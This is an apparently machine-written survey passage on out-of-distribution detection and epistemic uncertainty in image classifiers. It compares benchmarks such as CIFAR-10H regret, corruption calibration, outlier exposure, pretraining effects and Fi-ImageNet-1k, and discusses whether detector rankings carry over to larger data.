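The first premise, that epistemic uncertainty is high on unfamiliar inputs, depends on which extra training data would remove that uncertainty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, more training data normally means more photographs of animals and vehicles, which would not help it recognize a 7. Regret is also undefined for an image of a house number, because there is no true probability that a 7 is a cat or a truck.

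Li and colleagues support this point by considering unlimited ID data. A Bayesian model would then become certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but there would be just as many OOD inputs as before. They illustrate this with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and a Laplace approximation to estimate the classifier's epistemic uncertainty. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a classifier with no epistemic uncertainty.

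The experiment may overstate the problem for full networks, because only the last layer's weights were uncertain, and enough images of three classes will determine those. If all the weights are uncertain, the network's response to house numbers may remain largely undetermined no matter how many training images there are, and the predictions of an ensemble's members could continue to differ on those inputs. But the differences would depend on the architecture and the training procedure as much as on what the data leave unknown.

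Training a classifier also doesn't require it to learn features that would reveal a new class. This explains the near-chance result on dogs for the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified its own three classes with 95% accuracy, so poor training wasn't the cause, but it mapped dogs to almost the same region of feature space as cats.

To see how far this limits larger networks, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, using three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each combination of network and OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both ID and OOD features. Ordinary detectors never get such examples, so Li and colleagues used the oracle's score on new images to estimate the best score any feature-based detector could achieve. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle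 couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

Li and colleagues ran a second oracle experiment to test whether the Mahalanobis score makes good use of the information in the features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, so the ordinary score had been diluting useful directions with irrelevant ones.

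However, the useful directions depended on the OOD set. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. We would expect this because the likelihood ratio also changes with the OOD set.

Scores based on the logits have a different problem. They measure how hard it is to choose among the trained classes, and that can be hard even for a familiar image. A photograph of a desk, for example, may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are all ImageNet classes. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to separate ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs were only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident on unfamiliar images. They were as confident on striped textures, an OOD class, as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

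### Testing against human labels

These arguments show that how well a network detects another dataset can differ from how well it measures epistemic uncertainty, but not how often this happens in practice. Measuring that requires the true probabilities of the labels, which ordinary datasets don't record. CIFAR-10H approximates them with about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 out of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and five call it a dog, one can take the true probabilities to be 0.9 and 0.1. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 then has a regret of 0.29 under log loss.

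Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to compare fourteen methods, including MC dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks, which directly output a distribution over the class probabilities. All used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels. For each method, the procedure was:

1. Sort the test images by the method's epistemic uncertainty.
2. Accept the images with the lowest uncertainty, up to some fraction of the test set, and average their regret.
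3. Repeat this for every fraction and average the results.
4. Rescale the average so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one.

They also ranked the methods by AUROC, using CIFAR-100 as the near set and OpenOOD's four far sets for CIFAR-10, which include SVHN. Two further rankings came from active learning and selective prediction. In selective prediction, a model abstains on its least certain inputs, and its score depends on its loss on the rest. The table shows the Spearman rank correlations between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

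| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Regret with two different seeds | 0.93 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 |
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 |
| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |

Unstable training can't explain the low correlations with OOD detection, since the regret ranking hardly changed between seeds. A researcher who knew which methods detect SVHN and the other far sets best would have learned almost nothing from this about which ones locate their own reducible error on CIFAR-10.

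The individual scores also fit the usual labels poorly. Evidential networks had the best regret score, 0.153, while deep ensembles came eighth with 0.478. NatPN scored 1.858, far worse than a random ordering. For 13 of the 14 methods, the estimate labelled *aleatoric* was better at detecting high regret than the one labelled *epistemic*, though often only slightly.

The correlation of 0.04 depends on the choice of loss. When the loss was the Brier score or the error rate, the regret ranking agreed better with OOD detection, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.53. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. In the cat example, it gives a regret of 0.245. The error rate gives a regret of zero because the network still picks the most likely class.

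Regret rankings under two different losses correlated with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44, no higher than some of their correlations with OOD detection. Anyone measuring regret therefore has to choose a loss first, and there is no single "true" ranking by epistemic uncertainty that OOD detection fails to reproduce.

Agreement also varies between datasets. Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight image collections with several labels per image, from plankton to tree species. On the five where the regret ranking was stable across seeds, its median correlation with OOD detection was 0.21. On APPA-REAL, where people guessed ages from photographs of faces, the correlation was moderate, at 0.64 for near-OOD images, which included dolls and drawings, and 0.47 for far-OOD images.

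Each dataset had one architecture and three seeds, except APPA-REAL, which had five seeds. There were also only fourteen methods. If they are treated as a random sample of all the methods one could test, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. Several are also closely related, such as two versions of MC dropout, so the sample is effectively smaller.

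Regret as measured here also includes error that more data would not remove. Paplhám and colleagues compare the network with a predictor that can represent any probabilities, so the regret includes errors from a poor architecture or imperfect training. The human labels in CIFAR-10H come from a different process than the single labels used to train the networks, so a network trained on more CIFAR-10 photographs with one label each might never reproduce the disagreement among fifty people.

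The low correlation shows that an AUROC on SVHN is poor evidence about uncertainty on the inputs the classifier was built for. The best defence of the old practice is that the regret test uses only familiar images. A method might estimate its reducible error poorly on CIFAR-10's test images and still become suitably uncertain on images very unlike them, so the two rankings could differ without either being wrong. OOD detection may therefore still be informative about uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

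The correlation of 0.96 with selective prediction partly reflects how the networks were trained. They were trained with one label per image, and about 69% of their expected loss against the human labels was regret, so ranking images by total loss or by regret gave almost the same order. The two rankings can differ when a network learns to predict how people disagree. If people split evenly between cat and dog and the network predicts an even split, the loss is high but the regret is zero. On one of the tree datasets, training on the full set of human labels lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.25.

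### Other benchmarks of the same methods

The view that one uncertainty score can't serve every purpose predates the regret test. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested epistemic uncertainty through OOD detection, with slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs as the OOD data. A full-spectrum evaluation would count these photographs as ID because their labels haven't changed.

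The Mahalanobis score came first on that test but didn't separate the network's correct predictions from its mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images. Like a milder version of the shuffled detector from the start of the section, it separates the two datasets but carries almost no information within the familiar one. Mucsányi and colleagues had also tuned the score on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one step stronger.

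This benchmark uses OOD detection to measure epistemic uncertainty, so it can't show whether OOD detection is a valid measure of it. For methods that produce several predictions per image, the textbook epistemic score is the disagreement among those predictions. It wasn't especially good at detecting OOD images, and other summaries of the predictions, such as the entropy of their average, often did better.

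Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy calculation were strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods tested on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same thing in practice. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may be correlated too, because networks make more avoidable errors on ambiguous images. They estimate that correlation at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. This weakens the CIFAR-10 evidence considerably, but not necessarily the ImageNet evidence, because Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet data alone would account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

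Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, kept the networks fixed and changed only the formula for epistemic uncertainty, which depends on the choice of loss. Log loss gives the entropy-based score, the Brier score gives the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean, and the error rate gives a score that depends only on disagreement about the top class. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55, the entropy-based score is 0.24 bits, but the error-rate score is zero because both networks choose "cat".

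These are their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Log loss | Brier score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

The deep ensemble is slightly ahead under log loss but well behind the Laplace approximation under the error rate. All three formulas are reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty, so the table can't show which method represents it more accurately. The log-loss formula detected OOD images best, but the formula based on the error rate worked best in active learning, apparently because a label is most useful where plausible models disagree about the answer. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier themselves warn that AUROC depends on both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test.

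The choice of task can also decide whether a method that needs more compute looks worthwhile. In the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, a single ordinary ImageNet network was highly competitive in selective prediction, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at far-OOD detection. Evidential networks were among the worst at detection in that benchmark, but came first in the regret test on CIFAR-10H. These two results don't directly contradict each other, because the datasets and networks differ, but readers who saw only one would form the opposite opinion of evidential networks from readers who saw only the other.

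Active learning is no more reliable as a substitute test of uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues found that choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues chose images by their true regret, which is possible when every training image has several human labels. On most of the collections, which range from plankton to trees, this worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Labelling an image with high regret can still do little to improve the network's predictions on other images.

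### When detection is the goal

OOD detection can be useful even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. A system that reads chest X-rays will sometimes receive an X-ray of a knee. Any lung disease it diagnoses from that image will be meaningless, so the hospital would want a warning. AUROC is a fair measure for this purpose, and the Neyman–Pearson argument supports its use by showing exactly what a good detector should approximate. The Mahalanobis score's failure to detect the network's ordinary mistakes wouldn't count against it here.

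The OOD test set has to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive, because rankings of detectors can reverse from one pair of datasets to another. Success on SVHN is direct evidence that a detector flags house numbers, but it is weaker evidence for other inputs the less they resemble SVHN images.

Li and colleagues advise researchers to decide first whether they want a model to detect a shift or to stay accurate despite it. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually rather have a model that still works on the new images than one that flags them all. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outlier images, it got better at detecting most sets of new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

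They consider an extra output for "anything else" the most natural fix for detecting new classes, provided that its training examples resemble later inputs. They tested this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines that used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They also advise caution in using ensembles and Bayesian methods as detectors, especially when in-distribution data are plentiful.

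Their last recommendation is to develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right target, but it has the same difficulty as the likelihood ratio. The probability depends on p_ood, so any such method has to assume something about out-of-distribution inputs before seeing them.

Many deployed systems need both kinds of warning, and then neither detection nor error prediction is enough alone. Suppose that a share π of all inputs is OOD, that answering one of them costs c, and that abstaining costs a. Let T(x) be the classifier's expected loss if x is a familiar input. Comparing the expected costs of answering and abstaining shows that the system should answer when

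T(x) + k · r(x) ≤ a, with k = π(c − a) / (1 − π).

If one input in a thousand is OOD, c is 1 and a is 0.1, then k is about 0.0009. An input ten times as typical of the OOD data as of the ID data then adds less than 0.01 to the left side, so the decision depends almost entirely on the expected loss. If the loss c from answering an OOD input is 100 instead, k is about 0.1 and the same input adds about 1, so the system abstains however confident the classifier is.

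## Whether results carry over to larger data and pretrained models

Someone who picks a detector by its CIFAR-10 results assumes that the methods will rank the same on other data. Usually they also assume that an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 means something close to 0.95 in use. The ranking can hold even when the AUROC doesn't. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.95 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.75 to 0.70 on hospital scans. Method A is still better, but given one in-distribution scan and one out-of-distribution scan, it misranks them a quarter of the time. Researchers comparing methods mostly need the ranking to carry over, while a hospital deciding whether to use any detector at all needs the AUROC to carry over.

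### Calibration on corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied the same uncertainty methods to small images, large images, text and advertising data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. For the advertising data, where the model predicts clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

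They also tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data to improve calibration. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions with similar confidence. The table gives medians over the corrupted versions of each dataset, and lower is better for both measures.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier | ImageNet, Brier | Ads, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE | ImageNet, ECE | Ads, ECE |
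|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.373 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.363 | – | 0.512 | 0.064 | – | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.416 | 0.723 | 0.379 | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.385 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
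| Mean-field inference in the last layer only | 0.431 | 0.766 | 0.396 | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.127 |

On CIFAR-10, ensembles kept their calibration best as corruption increased. At the 75th percentile of the corrupted versions, their ECE was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout, 0.180 for temperature scaling and 0.288 for the plain network. At the 25th percentile, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031), so good calibration on nearly clean images did not predict good calibration on badly corrupted ones.

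The ensemble has the best median Brier score on all three datasets. It also did best on newsgroup posts and on the bacterial DNA data from Ren and colleagues. It beat a single ImageNet network at far-OOD detection in the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues. These results are good evidence that the ensemble's lead carries over.

Dropout's rank carries over less well, falling from second on CIFAR-10 to fifth of six on ImageNet, behind the plain network. Ovadia and colleagues call the order consistent across the two image datasets, and 11 of the 15 pairs of methods keep their order, but three of the four reversals involve dropout. By ECE, dropout is still second on ImageNet. The Brier score also rewards accurate and informative predictions, so dropout probably did worse on those qualities rather than on calibration. Tuning may have contributed, because Ovadia and colleagues tuned the methods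 on every dataset except ImageNet.

Mean-field inference did best under heavy shift on MNIST, the easiest dataset. It came third on CIFAR-10 and last by a wide margin on the advertising data, and Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. Its results on the retinopathy data varied just as widely with tuning.

Even when the ranking of methods carries over to new data, the best method can still perform poorly. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, the ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

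### Outlier exposure at scale

Unlike ensembles, outlier exposure requires auxiliary training images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested it on both small and large datasets in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection, but its unfamiliar images come from held-out classes, usually of the same dataset.

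The CIFAR-10 column below averages results over six OOD sets, including SVHN. The large-scale tests use a ResNet-50 and cover ImageNet and fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. The last column averages results from ten of these tests. All figures are AUROCs in percent, with the maximum logit as the score.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | New ImageNet classes, easy / hard | New bird species, easy / hard | All large-scale tests |
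|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 80.28 / 75.05 | 88.29 / 79.33 | 82.71 |
| Outlier exposure, 300,000 random images | 98.58 | – | – | – |
| Outlier exposure, Places | – | 82.42 / 75.58 | 79.16 / 73.83 | 78.88 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | – | 79.37 / 72.55 | 75.19 / 70.28 | 71.51 |

Outlier exposure removes about three quarters of the remaining error on CIFAR-10. But on larger data it performs worse than ordinary training, by 3.8 points with scene photographs from Places and by 11.2 points with YFCC15M, a collection of web photographs.

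The reversal is less uniform than it looks from the averages. With Places as the auxiliary data, outlier exposure still helped a little on new ImageNet classes, and the largest loss was on birds. In two of the ten tests, a detector scores higher if it flags corrupted photographs or drawings of *trained* classes, which it should accept under a full-spectrum evaluation. Without those two tests, outlier exposure with Places still trails, 80.81 to 84.05.

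Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the auxiliary images resemble the test images. They measured the average distance in feature space from each OOD test image to its closest auxiliary images. Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both small and large datasets. The 300,000 random images happen to lie close to the usual OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Replacing them with YFCC15M, which is about 50 times larger, did not improve detection on CIFAR-10, so the number of auxiliary images isn't what matters. CIFAR-10 results for outlier exposure therefore depend on guessing well what the OOD test images will look like, which is harder when they could be almost anything.

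Simple scores carried over better. In the tables of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the free energy averages 94.5 on the six CIFAR-10 tests and 79.35 on eight large-scale tests, the maximum logit 94.4 and 79.33, the maximum softmax probability 93.4 and 78.1, and ODIN 92.2 and 76.3. (ODIN's CIFAR-10 average is recalculated from its six separate scores, since the printed average repeats one of them.) The large-scale averages are about 15 points lower but keep the same order, though the first two are practically tied.

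### What pretraining does to the notion of OOD

A network trained only on CIFAR-100 gets no labelled pictures of cars, because CIFAR-100 has no class for them, but pretraining usually includes many. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10, which does include cars, as the OOD set, this raised the best AUROC from about 85% to 96%. They also estimated human performance at 96% by trying the task themselves.

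| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Maximum softmax, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

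Overlap between the pretraining and test data may explain part of the jump. ImageNet-21k covers much of both CIFAR datasets, including cars, ships, dogs and frogs, so the network may recognise cars as cars and therefore as something other than a CIFAR-100 class. Knowing the labels probably helps, since in the table transformers pretrained without labels scored 4.3 points lower than those pretrained with them, at nearly equal accuracy. But overlap alone isn't enough, because the smaller BiT was also pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21k and did worse than the earlier record. A direct test would delete every class related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data and train again.

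Pretraining can also change how detectors rank on the same test images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability beat the Mahalanobis score by about 22 points in the ResNets that Szyc and colleagues trained from scratch. With the pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score is ahead, by 98.42% to 97.68%. Some of the gap in the ResNets may come from the implementation, since Keshtmand and colleagues got a much better Mahalanobis result on this pair.

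For a pretrained network, an "out-of-distribution" image can be one whose class is missing from the final list of labels, or one unlike anything in its training data, including the pretraining data. For a CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, a car fits both descriptions reasonably well. For the pretrained transformer, it fits only the first, since ImageNet-21k contains cars. The 96% result is still useful for a system that will encounter cars, but it is weaker evidence about objects that ImageNet-21k lacks.

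Researchers still use the old test pairs with pretrained networks. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) fine-tunes two ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and uses SVHN and Places365 as OOD data. House numbers are not an ImageNet class, so label overlap is less of a concern with SVHN than with CIFAR-10. SVHN is also the easier test, and Fort and colleagues report AUROCs of around 98% or higher on it.

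### A test set made from labelling errors

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked for harder OOD images inside ImageNet itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues went through these as follows:

1. Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of similar ImageNet classes.
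2. If the two agreed, their verdict stood.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image got a verdict only if all three could agree.

They admitted 655 images, covering 522 kinds of object. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained unresolved. Even among the 474 images labelled in ReImageNet as outside ImageNet's classes, 197 showed an object from one of them.

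The next table compares a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with EVA02-L, a much stronger network with extensive pretraining. Each figure is the best result from 21 detectors. FPR@95 here uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images.

| OOD set | Images | ResNet-50, FPR@95 | EVA02-L, FPR@95 | Best detector for EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 31.4% | 1.2% | ViM |
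| NINCO | 5,879 | 59.4% | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 64.1% | 18.8% | NECO |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 73.1% | 33.1% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 80.2% | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

The stronger network removes more than two thirds of the misses on NINCO but less than a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1k. NINCO's images were checked by hand for trained classes. The best of the eight supervised networks reaches 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With 655 images, the standard error is about 1.9 points, far too small to explain the gap to NINCO.

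The selection favours difficult images. Each image was added to ImageNet as a supposed example of some class, then accepted by people who checked whether it was one. This process keeps images that look like a trained class, and 358 of the 655 show a close sibling of the class they were filed under, such as another breed of dog or a related species. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. The 65.0% miss rate was measured on this small group of lookalikes, and a system whose unfamiliar inputs are more varied should miss fewer.

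Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't use detector scores to choose the images in their set, so it avoids the circularity of grading OOD data by observed difficulty. The older ImageNet-O has that problem because its makers picked images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

ImageNet's training images were collected in a similar way, so they probably include similar mistakes. If some Denison barbs are labelled "electric ray" there too, the network has learned to classify them that way, and a detector that accepts them as in-distribution is reproducing the training labels. Fi-ImageNet-1k would then partly test for contamination in the training set.

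Contamination also makes OOD detection look worse at ImageNet scale, because some images in the OOD sets show classes the model was trained on. Across 11 popular OOD sets for ImageNet, EVA02-L's average FPR@95 is 22.6% on the full versions and 12.2% on small cleaned samples. On one of them, Species, it drops from 40.2% to 15.1%. Some of the apparent fall in performance from CIFAR to ImageNet is therefore due to contamination.

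### Whether the CIFAR winners win again

Results on these datasets mostly don't carry over to larger data and pretrained models. In the seed experiment by Szyc and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score never placed higher than fourth of seven on CIFAR-10, but refined versions of it are the best detectors for six of the eight supervised networks on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Mahalanobis++ scales all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances, and a relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together.

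Plain Mahalanobis has a lower FPR@95 than the maximum softmax probability on only four of the eight networks, but the refined version, Mahalanobis++, does on all eight. On DINOv3, the largest network, the plain score misses 93.0% of the OOD images, close to the 95% expected from guessing, while the relative version of Mahalanobis++ misses 64.4%.

ASH, which removes many of a network's feature activations before computing a score, did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on larger data. With the maximum logit, it reached 95.50% AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in the tests by Wang and colleagues, ahead of the free energy and the maximum softmax probability. A variant of ASH used with a vision transformer missed 95.7% of the images on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The two experiments differ in data, network and form of ASH, so they don't show which difference caused the poor result.

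No detector has emerged as the best in every setting either. With EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ comes first on seven of the 15 OOD sets, and six other detectors each come first on at least one. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, 11 of the 21 detectors are within three points of the best, so the order near the top is uncertain there too.

### "Unseen" for models trained on web images

The distinction between unfamiliar labels and unfamiliar images matters most for vision-language models such as CIFAR-independent classifiers like CLIP. These models are trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images to produce similar feature vectors for an image and its matching text. They classify an image by comparing it with the class names, so they need no training on CIFAR or ImageNet. Their training images almost certainly include most kinds of object.

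Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes, without any example images, and it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 94.8%. This works only because CLIP already connects the word "automobile" with pictures of cars.

Usually, though, nobody has a list of the OOD classes. NegLabel, one of the methods that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, uses a large pool of other names as a substitute. If A is the image's total similarity to the ID names and B its total similarity to the other names, with each similarity exponentiated as in softmax, the score is

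s = A / (A + B),

and a low score marks the image as OOD. Suppose a Denison barb has A = 4. If the pool contains "Denison barb", B might be 16 and the score 0.2. If the pool contains only unrelated things such as teapots, B might be 0.1 and the score 0.98, so the fish passes as an ImageNet class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several pools with eight vision-language models. The table gives the average FPR@95.

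| Other names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet entries far from every ImageNet class | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4's suggestions of close siblings for each class | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| Both | 58.8% | 40.7% | 5.2% |
| The correct names of the OOD objects | 13.8% | 5.3% | – |

The ranking of the pools depends on the test set. The WordNet pool does far better on plants but worse on the lookalikes, so a researcher who tested only on plants would pick the wrong pool for Fi-ImageNet-1k.

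The last row is the most informative, although it can't serve as a detector because it uses the correct names. SigLIP2-g, one of the eight models, has an FPR@95 of 71.8% with no extra names, 51.2% with both pools and 6.0% with the correct names. Its features already distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet's classes, even though the objects' names aren't on the original list. The difficulty is guessing which names to add, which is another form of the problem that p_ood is unknown.

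### Photographs that did not exist before

Researchers can test a pretrained model on things it hasn't seen by taking new photographs. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) warn that scores on ImageNet-OOD may be too high because its images come from ImageNet-21k, which many networks were pretrained on. Their dataset has 3.1 million photographs of 444 kinds of small object, from almonds and wheat grains to glass and stones, taken by a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. The objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue background. Each photograph shows a different object, which rules out the kind of duplicates found in CIFAR.

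The four classification tasks cover seven classes of almonds, 12 of wheat, 29 of kernels and 324 of food in general. The near-OOD set for each task consists of the food classes left out of training, and the far-OOD set contains 51 non-food classes. Both sets come from the same machine as the ID data, so a detector can't rely on camera differences or traces of resizing. An "extreme" set, with images from ImageNet, Places365 and other collections, does contain those cues.

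The labels are still rough. For the wheat task, "near" covers 375 classes, which include barley, which a layperson might take for wheat, but also sweets and spices. An average over that set mixes very hard cases with quite easy ones. New photographs may also show familiar objects. A model trained on web images may well have learned to recognize almonds, though it is less likely to have learned to tell 12 kinds of wheat apart.

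Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors that work on an already trained network and concluded that robust detection remains unsolved even on the far and extreme sets. This is more worrying than a poor score on lookalikes. Far-OOD tests on CIFAR make detecting clearly foreign objects, such as a piece of glass in a food sorter, look almost solved.

Han and colleagues applied a similar near and far grading to plankton classes in a 2025 workshop paper. Specialised datasets like these are more useful for estimating how well a detector will perform in a similar application than for predicting how detectors will rank on other data. The operator of a grain-sorting machine can use a miss rate from the wheat task as a rough forecast for their own machine, which no CIFAR-10 score could provide. But they have little reason to expect the best detector on wheat to also be the best on plankton.
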